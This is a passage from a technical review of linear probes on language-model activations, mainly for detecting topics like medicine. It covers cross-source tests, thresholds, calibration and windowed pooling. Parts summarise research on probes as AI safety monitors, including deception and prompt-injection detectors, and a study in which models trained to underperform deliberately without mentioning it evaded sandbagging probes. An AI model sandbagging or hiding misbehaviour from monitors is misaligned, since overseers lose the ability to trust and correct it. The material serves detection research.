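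Geometry gives an idea of how large a drop to expect. Suppose medical content shifts the average journal passage by a vector u_J and the average forum post by u_F. A difference of means fitted on journals has the direction w = u_J, so the average scores of medical and other forum posts differ by

w · u_F = ‖u_J‖ ‖u_F‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two shifts. If forum spelling and tone move all posts by the same amount, they cancel out of this difference, although they may push every post to one side of the cut-off. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on journals, the scores are normally distributed, and the shifts have the same length and the scores the same spread in both sources. The AUROC on forum posts is then:

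| cos θ | AUROC on forum posts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

The two directions can therefore differ quite a lot before the ranking suffers badly. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) plots the line from the average human-written text to the average machine-written text in several domains. The lines point in broadly the same direction, and the line for Reddit posts differs most from the others. A plot shows only a few of the thousands of dimensions, so the full directions may agree less well. For medicine, a researcher could take the difference of means in each source and compute the cosine between the two directions.

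### Proficiency probes on unfamiliar corpora

Probes for other properties have often done much worse on new sources, and topic is one suspected cause. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained linear and non-linear probes on activations from seven embedding models to predict how well language learners write. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, graded from beginner (A1) to advanced (C1 and C2 combined). They tested the probes first on held-out essays from the same mix of corpora, then on a corpus left out of training.

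Their measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is

κ = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error after shuffling the predictions)

where errors are counted in levels. A kappa of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Averaged over all models, probes and layers, kappa fell from 0.587 on the familiar mixture to 0.379 on new corpora, a drop of about 35%. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

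Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the probes had learned correlations between proficiency and properties of each corpus, such as language and topic. All 488 essays in one English corpus answer the same question, and 76% are at level B2 or above. In the Italian corpus, 96% are at A2 or B1. A probe that detects the essay question or the language can therefore predict the level fairly well without measuring the quality of the writing.

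Several details suggest that topic is only part of the explanation, though the study did not test it separately. For five of the nine corpora, leaving out the corpus also removes its language from the training data. The length baseline, which can't detect topic, also lost a quarter of its kappa. Some of the drop may come from how kappa is calculated, because shuffled predictions have small errors in a corpus that spans only two levels, so each real error lowers kappa more. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also cite an essay-scoring study by Chi and colleagues (2026), whose probes reached a kappa of about 0.67 on essay questions left out of training. Those essays all came from similar groups of American students, so a change of topic alone need not ruin a proficiency probe.

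Research on genre has a similar problem with topic. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* uses six collections that each represent one genre, such as Amazon pages for reviews and StackExchange for instructions, and each collection leans towards certain topics. Topic is easy to read from activations, so a probe for a property that correlates with topic can easily end up relying on topic. Conversely, a topic probe may rely on language, genre or writing skill.

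### Deception probes and a better choice of directions

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) averaged Llama-3.1-8B's layer-15 activations over each response, which gives vectors much like those of a topic probe. They trained a logistic regression on these vectors to detect deception in role-play scenarios. On three other datasets, this probe's AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction for at least two of the datasets.

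To find parts of the role-play data that would carry over, they took its 100 main directions of variation and searched for a subset on which a probe, still trained on role-play, did best on the new dataset. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUROC on the two hardest datasets rose from 0.706 to 0.929 and from 0.606 to 0.832. The search needs labelled examples from the new dataset, so these figures are upper limits for the method. Keeping the directions the original probe weighted most heavily did not help.

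A version that needs no new labels achieved part of the gain. A language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest along each direction, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to hold elsewhere. A probe on the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 and 0.662. A researcher could do the same for the medicine probe and drop a direction if the journal passages at one end have many citations and those at the other have none.

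### When the label and the source coincide

Cross-source tests are impossible when each class comes from its own source. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled the questions deductive, inductive or abductive (choosing the best explanation) according to the benchmark. A linear probe on the last token's activation at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the benchmark was necessarily also 100% accurate, because the labels were the same.

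Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the activations whatever they could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

The control can't support that conclusion. Regressing on source identity subtracts each source's average from its own vectors. If every medical passage comes from a journal and every other passage from a newspaper, both classes then average practically zero, and the difference of means disappears whether the probe was detecting journal prose or medicine. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a version that removes only the option count and response length.

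The other controls are also weak evidence that the probe detected format. Accuracy stayed near 100% on the two benchmarks with four answer options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. The reported accuracy of a classifier that uses only the number of options is 33.3%, but it should be 66.7%, because two options identify every abductive question. The experiment shows that perfect accuracy was uninformative in this design, but it doesn't show which property the probe detected.

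This problem applies to topic, and the remedy is to collect the missing combinations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that seem to detect whether a model recognises a test. It varies the prompt's purpose and format in a two-by-two design and finds that the probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks.

A small set of examples in which topic and source conflict may be enough to test the medicine probe. If the training data contain only medical journals and general newspapers, the researcher can test the probe on 100 newspaper articles about health and 100 physics papers. The probe should rank the health articles higher if it detects medicine, giving an AUROC near 1, or the physics papers higher if it detects journal prose, giving an AUROC near 0.

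### Changing the language

Translation changes nearly every word of a passage but keeps its subject. A researcher can translate the held-out passages of both classes into Korean, for example, and apply the English-trained probe. She should not use translated training passages, because the probe might have fitted their specific content. An English TF-IDF classifier matches almost no words in Korean text, so outperforming it there is very weak evidence for the probe. Running the classifier on the passages translated back into English gives a fairer baseline.

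Direct tests of linear topic probes across languages or sources seem to be rare. The SIB-200 dataset is suitable for such tests because it has the same sentences in 194 languages, labeled with seven topics. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) uses it to study how topic classifiers transfer between languages, with either character sequences or frozen activations from multilingual BERT as input. This is close to linear probing on averaged activations, but the classifiers are small neural networks and the activations come from one special token. SIB-200 has only 701 training sentences and 204 test sentences, which is enough to detect large losses in accuracy but not small ones. The earlier result on sorting scientific papers with sparse-autoencoder features involved a shift in time, since the test papers came from later years.

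The test closest in subject matter is in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal report by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful requests about bioweapons from harmless ones, using activations from a middle layer. One test set contained prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On this set, the AUROC was 0.90 for raw activations and 0.96 for sparse-autoencoder features. The classifiers therefore kept most of their ability to rank prompts despite a very large change in surface form.

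Individual cases were less reassuring. For example, the raw-activation classifier labeled a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia differently depending on whether it was written in standard spelling or texting shorthand. The same change in spelling would arise if a medicine probe trained on journals were applied to patient forums.

Bricken and colleagues also found that requests for academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headings, were associated with the harmless label in their training data. They made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, each ending with a different formatting request, and the classifiers marked nearly all 900 as harmless. These classifiers used the last token or the maximum over tokens. With mean pooling, a 25-token ending on a 400-token passage gets only 6% of the weight, so the effect should be smaller.

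The choice of layer may matter more when a probe is applied across languages than within one. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) trained probes in one language to predict whether a question lay within a model's knowledge, then tested them in others. The probes transferred poorly in the lowest layers, best in the middle layers of Llama and somewhat higher layers of Qwen, and less well in the final layers. Even at the best layer, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English but 79% accurate in Khmer. If a topic probe will be used on several languages, the researcher should choose its layer using validation passages in more than one language.

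### Keeping the words and changing the subject

Patient forums and medical journals share many words, so a probe could pass the cross-source test by detecting vocabulary alone. Matched-wording tests check for this by including texts that use medical words but are about other topics, and texts about medicine that avoid medical words.

Non-medical passages that use medical words as metaphors can serve as negatives. A newspaper column might say that the economy is in intensive care, that the finance minister misread the symptoms and that his prescription has side effects. The researcher can collect or write 100 such passages about economics, cars and computers. She also needs 100 medical passages without the usual terms, such as a son's account of a father who keeps getting lost in his own house and calls the son by an uncle's name. One way to choose them is to exclude any passage that contains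 one of the 50 words with the highest TF-IDF weights. People should check the labels, because some passages will be borderline.

| Positives | Negatives | Likely result for a word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medical passages | Passages with medical metaphors | False alarms |
| Medical passages without the usual terms | Ordinary other passages | Missed passages |
| Medical passages without the usual terms | Passages with medical metaphors | AUROC below 0.5 |

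The last combination is the hardest, because each class has the vocabulary expected of the other. An AUROC of 0.80 there would be better evidence that context contributes than an AUROC of 0.98 on ordinary passages. With 100 passages in each class, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish the probe from a word counter.

The hard negatives in AxBench are built in a similar way. For each concept, Wu and colleagues had a language model list related phrases, keep those with more than one meaning, and write texts that use them in an unrelated sense. The AxBench scores given earlier combine these negatives with ordinary ones. If a probe has an AUROC of 1.0 against ordinary negatives and 0.8 against an equal number of hard ones, its overall AUROC is 0.9, so the two results are worth reporting separately. AxBench also uses the highest token score in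 each text as the text's score, so a single misleading word can raise it far more than it would under mean pooling.

The advantage of activations over word counts can grow when surface cues are misleading. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predict which capabilities a user's query requires, using three labels per query. The paper compares them with text-based classifiers on an ordinary test set and on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The table gives the share of queries with all three labels correct for Llama 3.1 8B.

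| Classifier | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Short word or character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe lost a third of its accuracy, so it too had depended on surface cues, but its lead over word counts doubled from 10.8 to 21.8 points. The embedding model's accuracy fell as much as that of the word-count methods, even though a different embedding model did about as well as the best probes on ordinary sentences from company reports. A topic probe could likewise match TF-IDF on ordinary medical passages and still be much better on metaphors, so the test is worth running even when the usual comparison shows no difference.

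### Deleting the telltale words

An easier test is to delete the most predictive words from the texts and apply the same probe again. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after this deletion, and interprets the drop as a sign that the probes relied on surface cues instead of meaning.

The probes depended on the deleted words, but an AUROC below 0.10, like the low scores in *PoolBench*, means the probe ranked the texts in reverse. It could still detect a difference between the altered texts, and flipping its output would give an AUROC above 0.90.

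Such a reversal can happen if the deleted words had outweighed evidence pointing the other way. Suppose malicious prompts score 4 from their telltale words and −1 from the rest of the text, perhaps because they are longer, while harmless prompts score 0. The malicious prompts then rank above the harmless ones, with a total of 3, but deleting the telltale words lowers their total to −1 and completely reverses the ranking. The deletions could also cause the reversal by leaving gaps in the malicious prompts that the probe had learned to treat as harmless. Training a new probe on the altered texts would show how much information remains, although that probe could also rely on such gaps.

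*The Illusion of Intent* also includes a test on malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary. In a preliminary study, training on such pairs made probes much better at distinguishing the malicious prompts from the harmless ones, which again suggests that the activations contain information that the original probes did not use.

Removing information that a probe relies on can lower its AUROC. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports drops of 8 to 38 points when researchers filtered out text that gave a model's behaviour away, such as revealing instructions or reasoning. The researchers also trained models to misbehave without mentioning it. On these models, probes for deliberate underperformance scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and probes for bias scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. A score of 0.51 is close to chance, which suggests the probe found almost no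 signal.

That failure should rarely affect topic probes, because a passage about medicine has to say something about medicine, whereas a model can underperform on purpose without any sign of it in the text. For the same reason, deleting topical words is a poor way to test a topic probe. Removing the three medical words from "The patient's tumour has shrunk since chemotherapy" leaves "The has shrunk since", which no reader could classify. A fair test uses a rewritten passage whose topic a person can still identify.

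### Same subject, different request

Schwarz tested whether probes for harmful requests could distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same subject. For each of five models, he fitted a difference of means on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary requests, taking the maximum over tokens in each dimension. He then applied the probes to 70 matched pairs, written by a language model and reviewed by hand. Each pair contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation.

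| Classifier | General test set | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on general requests | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| TF-IDF trained on general requests | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Probes trained on other matched pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word TF-IDF trained on other matched pairs | – | 0.955 |

The probes kept more of their performance than TF-IDF did, but they flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs at the cut-offs chosen on general requests. They had flagged at most 1.2% of a separate set of 250 harmless prompts.

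The harmful request still scored higher than the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs. This can happen when the score depends mostly on the subject and only slightly on whether the request is harmful. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 9 and 8 for malware, and 5 and 4 for burglary. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but the legitimate malware request outscores the harmful burglary request, so the AUROC is only 0.75.

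Similar scores within a pair are a failure for a detector of intent, but they would be correct for a topic probe, because both requests are about malware. Likewise, a leaflet and a fundraising letter that both explain leukaemia treatment should count as medical, although their purposes differ. If their scores differ widely, the topic probe is responding to purpose.

Schwarz's probes may not have been good topic detectors. TF-IDF also flagged 66% to 80% of the legitimate requests, so vocabulary or phrasing alone could produce much of the effect. The requests in each pair also share the same form, which largely determined the harmfulness probes' outputs in *False Sense of Security*. Testing Schwarz's probes as topic detectors would require pairs with the same form and different subjects.

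Different training data can fix much of the failure. Probes trained on other matched pairs separated the requests almost perfectly, so the activations did contain the distinction. Classifiers trained on word counts from the same pairs did almost as well, so the pairs still differed in vocabulary. Another language model judged that the two requests had the same topic in 93% of comparisons but the same form in only 72%.

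Training on broader data may also help, even without matched pairs. Schwarz fitted another set of probes on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, using averaged activations and adjusting for covariance much as linear discriminant analysis does. These probes scored 0.945 to 0.974 on the matched pairs. Such an adjustment can worsen results on new data, as the earlier correlation example showed, but here the results improved. Schwarz changed the training data, the pooling and the prompt format together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

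If a researcher adds metaphors and passages without the usual terms to the medicine probe's training set, the test set should contain different kinds of metaphors and passages. Schwarz's classifiers trained on the 70 pairs scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs, but he built all three sets by the same rules. A medicine probe trained on medical metaphors about the economy might learn only that passages about the economy are negatives. Testing it on medical metaphors about cars and computers would show whether it had learned anything more general.

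## Using the score as a detector

A topic probe gives every passage a score. To find the medical passages in a collection, a detector flags those that score above a chosen cut-off. Its usefulness depends on how many medical and non-medical passages it flags at that cut-off. AUROC doesn't measure this directly, because it summarises the ranking over all possible cut-offs.

### Setting the cut-off

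The researcher should choose the cut-off, or threshold, on validation passages and measure its error rates on test passages. Where to put it depends on what each kind of error costs. If p is the probability that a passage is medical, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag every passage whose probability of being on the topic is above 1/21, or about 5%.

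In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind's researchers weighted errors by their seriousness when setting thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1. For a linear probe with mean pooling, raising it to 5 reduced the share of short attacks missed from 29.9% to 13.7%, but increased false alarms on ordinary short requests from 0.06% to 1.05%.

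### When the topic is rare

Suppose the medicine probe flags 95% of medical passages and 2% of other passages. On a test set of 300 medical and 300 other passages, it flags 285 medical passages and 6 others, so 98% of the passages it flags are medical.

Now suppose the researcher applies it to 100,000 passages, of which one in 1,000 is medical. The probe flags 95 of the 100 medical passages and 1,998 of the 99,900 others:

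95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

The probe's error rates are the same as before, but there are now 999 other passages for every medical one. This problem is not visible in the AUROC. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, the two error rates imply that the class means are 3.70 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is about 0.996.

For half the flags to be correct, the probe could flag only 95 of the 99,900 non-medical passages, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Keeping to that rate while still catching 95% of the medical passages would require an AUROC of about 0.9996. With a lower AUROC, raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more medical passages. The table shows this tradeoff for the original probe, assuming normally distributed scores.

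| Threshold | Medical passages caught | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on a balanced test set | 97% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Original example | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Half of all flags are right | 69% | 0.07% | 50% |
| Every flagged passage is more likely medical than not | 49% | 0.01% | 83% |

The lower rows depend heavily on the extreme tails of the distributions, where real scores may be far from normal.

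A detector can still be useful when only 4.5% of its flags are correct. A person who reads everything it flags finds one medical passage in every 22, compared with one in every 1,000 without the detector. But if a system deletes flagged passages or blocks users without anyone checking, nearly all of those deletions and blocks will be mistakes.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard to measure. With 300 negative test passages, the expected number of false alarms is 0.3, and seeing none is compatible with a true rate as high as 1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number of negatives needed. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent negatives, one can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α when

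(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05

Setting the threshold at the highest score among the negatives takes 59 negatives to keep the false-positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 to keep it below 0.1%. The negatives should be a random sample of the collection the probe will search. Only about three of 3,000 random passages will be medical, so the researcher can read the highest-scoring ones, set aside any that are medical, and use the highest remaining score as the threshold.

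### Reading the score as a probability

The sigmoid's output may be a poor estimate of the probability that a passage is medical. A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the passages it scores at 0.8 are medical, and likewise for other scores. Logistic regression tends to be overconfident when it has 4,096 weights and only 1,400 training passages, because it can separate them perfectly. The score from a difference of means is not on a probability scale.

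Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured calibration for probes that judge whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They grouped the answers by predicted probability and averaged the gap between that probability and the share that were correct. The average error was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. This method fits a logistic curve to the scores of a separate labelled set:

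p = 1 / (1 + e^−(cs + d))

where s is the score and c and d are the fitted numbers. The remaining error may be partly noise, since each test used only about 100 answers in ten groups. Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged as long as c is positive, so it can't improve AUROC.

A probe can be well calibrated. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* reports a calibration error of at most 0.010 on each of four kinds of text. Such a low error is easier to achieve when the probe separates the classes so well that nearly all its probabilities are close to the correct value, 0 or 1.

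A probe calibrated on balanced data also needs an adjustment when the topic is rare. If one passage in 1,000 is medical and only the proportions differ from the balanced data, Bayes' rule requires subtracting log 999, or 6.91, from the score. This lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.09.

### Moving a threshold to a new collection

A threshold can fail on new text even when the probe still ranks texts fairly well. Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on textbook prose and tested them on the same facts rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average, but for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the writing styles, so no single threshold could have worked well for all of them.

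A few labelled examples from the new collection can recover much of the accuracy lost by reusing an old threshold. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes to detect whether a video-language model had already seen the frames needed to answer a question. When they applied a threshold from a balanced set to data where only 13% to 29% of cases were positive, accuracy was about 23 percentage points lower than with the best threshold. Eight labelled examples recovered 92.7% of that loss. Eight are too few to set a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, though, because that rate depends on rare high-scoring negatives.

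In Gao's own experiment, carefully set thresholds performed poorly. His probes predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a single score above the threshold raised an alarm. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. A last-token probe raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases with a threshold meant to keep them to 10%. Gao had set the thresholds on 100 negative cases, enough by his formula, so he attributes the excess false alarms to a difference between the calibration and test cases.

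### Long documents and passing mentions

So far each passage has had a single topic and been about as long as the training passages. Suppose, as in the dilution example, that medical tokens score 2 on average and other tokens score 0. With a threshold of 1, mean pooling flags a long document only if more than half of it is about medicine. If the researcher raises the threshold to 1.6 because medicine is rare, more than 80% of the document has to be about medicine. A strict threshold therefore reduces false alarms partly by excluding mixed documents.

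Whether a probe should detect a topic mentioned only in passing depends on its purpose. If a politician's biography mentions a heart operation, someone sorting documents by main topic wants a medicine probe to ignore it, while someone looking for every discussion of surgery wants the probe to find it.

For the second purpose, the researcher can score the document in windows and keep the highest score. For example, a 4,000-token document with one 400-token section on medicine has an average score of 0.2, far below the threshold, but a 400-token window that coincides with the section scores 2. If the section is split evenly between two windows, each scores only 1. Starting a new window every 200 tokens solves this, because some window then contains at least 300 of the 400 medical tokens and scores at least 1.5. The extra windows add very little computation because they reuse the existing token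 scores.

More windows mean more chances of a false alarm. Gao calculates that if each window has an independent 5% chance of one, the risk for the whole document is 40.1% with ten windows and 64.2% with twenty. At 0.1% per window, twenty windows give about 2%. Neighbouring windows usually have similar scores, so the real figure should be lower, but the rate for single windows isn't enough to calculate it. The researcher should therefore take the highest window score from each of a set of whole documents, as long as the ones she will search, and use those scores to set the threshold.

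### Very long inputs to Gemini

The Gemini researchers trained most of their probes only on short inputs, using activations from the layer halfway through the model. They then tested the probes on long inputs, which averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly code, with a short request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code. The table compares four probes with asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly.

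| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Mean pooling missed nearly all the long attacks because a 9,000-token request makes up only 1% of a 900,000-token average. The moving average found them but raised far more false alarms. It gives half the weight to the latest token and a quarter to the one before, so a few high-scoring tokens anywhere in the input can trigger it. The windowed attention probe caught nearly as many long attacks as the moving average, with less than a tenth of its false alarms. It also passes its activations through a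 small neural network, so windows alone may not explain the difference. Training on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times the computing resources.

The mean-pooled probe was arguably right about the topic of these inputs, since they were almost entirely about ordinary code. But the researchers needed to know whether an input contained an attack request anywhere.

Averaging works well when the whole text is on one topic. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, the same researchers classified news items as being about politics, technology or entertainment. The linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.97 on all three, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the best of the more complex probes. It did much worse on questions of ethics, and the researchers attribute this to training settings chosen for larger probes.

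### False alarms from technical terms

Another weakness of window scoring is that one or two words can give a short window a high score. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied this problem in probes that look for dangerous requests about biology and chemistry. They had a language model write harmless prompts, such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and questions about word origins, around 64 biological terms. They then had a second model rate how suspicious each prompt was, and kept the 448 it rated clearly innocent. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the main biology test sets.

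He et al. blame these false alarms on pooling rules that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. They note that the false alarms persisted even when the training data contained many harmless texts about biology. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one isolated term counts for less. During training they also penalise scores that vary sharply within harmless texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful exchanges caught. But pooling can't be the whole explanation, because a language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse on the 448 prompts.

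Their comparison with mean pooling suggests that the best rule depends on the length of the text. They used a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, with a maximum score of 100. With Llama-3.1-8B, mean pooling scored 30.6 at separating dangerous chemistry requests from harmless chemistry questions, and the eight-window rule scored 68.0. On medical reports, where the task was to recognise high-stakes situations, mean pooling scored 88.5 and the eight-window rule 79.9. The texts averaged about 3,000 tokens in the dangerous-request datasets and about 300 in the high-stakes datasets. The tasks also differ, so length may not fully explain the reversal.

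Single words can also mislead probes that don't use windows. An attention probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

A crossword clue about a disease would also be a false alarm for a topic probe, since the passage is a word puzzle. The risk is greatest in short texts, because a one-token term makes up 1/20 of a 20-token prompt but only 1/400 of a 400-token passage, although attention can carry its influence into later tokens. The probes of He and colleagues still make errors on long, harmless expert conversations full of technical vocabulary, but a topic probe for biology should flag these, so doing so would not be an error.

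### Whether the score measures the amount

With mean pooling, the score should rise with the share of a document that is about the topic. If m is that share, the expected score is

s = m × s_on + (1 − m) × s_off

where s_on and s_off are the average scores of text on and off the topic. The mixed paragraphs in the study of company reports followed this pattern, with higher scores for paragraphs that had more sentences on the topic.

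The formula gives the share only if s_on and s_off are the same for every document, and they probably aren't. Suppose off-topic text scores 0, a leaflet full of medical terms scores 4, and a plainly worded diary about an illness scores 1. A document that is half leaflet and half off-topic text then scores 2, twice as much as the diary, even though the diary is entirely about illness. The score is better for comparing documents of a similar kind than for estimating what percentage of a document is on topic.

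The sigmoid further distorts the estimate of how much of a document is on the topic. If medical text scores 6 and other text scores −6, a document that is three-quarters medical scores 3, which the sigmoid turns into 0.95. Calibration doesn't fix this, because a calibrated score of 0.7 means that 70% of the passages with that score are medical, which doesn't tell us how much of any one passage is.

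Without mean pooling, there is less reason to expect the score to track the amount of relevant content. Ben-Ami and colleagues' probes used the last token's activations and were trained only to detect whether evidence had appeared. On videos with up to 11 pieces of evidence, the score rose with the share of evidence shown so far, but the rank correlation was only 0.378 after accounting for how much of the video had played.

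### Compared with asking a language model

Instead of using a probe, one can ask a language model whether a passage is about medicine. In the company-report study, probes were more accurate than the same models' own answers. In other studies, the strongest language models have usually done slightly better than probes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for high-stakes conversations caught 43% of cases, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. If the target occurred in one of every 1,000 conversations, only 4% of the probe's flags and 5% of the classifier's would be correct, so neither would work alone. On Google DeepMind's weighted error, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and the windowed attention probe 2.64%, with wide margins of error.

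The probe's advantage is that it needs little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* estimates that its probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute needed to ask a language model. For high-stakes conversations, the estimate is about one millionth of the compute used by a medium-sized model. Both figures assume that the probed model is already processing the text for another purpose, so obtaining its activations takes no extra compute.

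Searching a stored collection requires running the model on every passage to get the activations. This takes nearly as much compute as asking the same model for a one-word answer about each passage, though a probe at a middle layer needs only the first half of the network. The saving grows with the number of topics, because one run provides activations for any number of probes.

The two methods also work well together. The Gemini researchers used the probe alone for most inputs and sent the roughly 8% with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower measured error than either method alone. The high-stakes study similarly sent on the conversations with scores closest to the median, which makes sense because its test sets were balanced. If only one passage in 1,000 is medical, however, the passage with the median score is almost certainly not medical, and the passages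 worth checking are those with the highest scores.

In the rare-topic example, the language model would read only the 2,093 flagged passages, about 2% of the collection. Suppose that, like the probe, it accepts 95% of medical passages and 2% of others, and that its errors are independent of the probe's. It then keeps 90 medical passages and 40 others, so 69% of the final flags are correct. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the language model may well misclassify the same passages as the probe. If it wrongly accepts 20% of the probe's false alarms, only 18% of the final flags are correct.

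## Whether the model uses the direction the probe finds

A medicine probe that works on new sources and on matched wording is evidence that the activations predict the topic. Two other claims are about how the direction affects the model. One is that adding the probe direction to the activations changes what the model writes, and the other is that removing it makes the model worse at some task. A direction can pass the test for one of these three claims and fail the tests for the others.

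Scoring held-out passages tests only prediction, because the model's output plays no part in it. Steering tests whether adding the direction has an effect. While the model writes, the researcher changes each token's activation at one layer to

aᵢ′ = aᵢ + c ŵ

where ŵ is the probe direction scaled to length 1 and c sets the strength of the push. The probe's score is bound to rise, so the evidence has to come from the text. It should turn towards medicine, and more so than under a random direction that disturbs the model equally.

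To test removal, the researcher projects the direction out of every activation:

aᵢ′ = aᵢ − (ŵ · aᵢ) ŵ

If ŵ is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), removing the component along ŵ leaves (0, 4). When this is done to every activation, every passage gets the same probe score, b. We can then test whether the model does worse, for example at predicting the next word in medical passages.

### Why a good detector can be a poor push

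In the earlier example of medical content and formal style, the discriminant weights were (1, −0.8), which cancel much of the variation in style. But the average medical passage differs from the others by (1, 0). Pushing the activations along (1, −0.8) would also lower the second number, which reflects only style.

Multiplying the discriminant weights by the covariance matrix gives (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), which again points along the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker use the general form of this result to explain why the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it.

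Averaging adds another mismatch, because the model never computes with a passage vector. It predicts each word from the activations of single tokens. Suppose that 10% of the tokens in medical passages are words like "patient", whose activations are shifted by 10 units along a direction u₁ that identifies such words. The other 90% are shifted by 1 unit along u₂, which carries the context. The difference of means is then

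0.1 × 10 u₁ + 0.9 × 1 u₂ = u₁ + 0.9 u₂

Adding the probe's direction to the activation of "the" gives it a component that normally occurs only in the activations of words like "patient". The model may do nothing useful with that component, even though it helps the probe detect the topic.

### Detection and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker moved the direction gradually from a discriminant to the difference of means by raising the constant λ in regularised discriminant analysis. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much a push along the direction widened the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive against negative words after the start of a restaurant or shop review. They compared all directions at strengths that changed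 the model's predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount, so that no direction would have a larger effect merely because it disturbed the model more.

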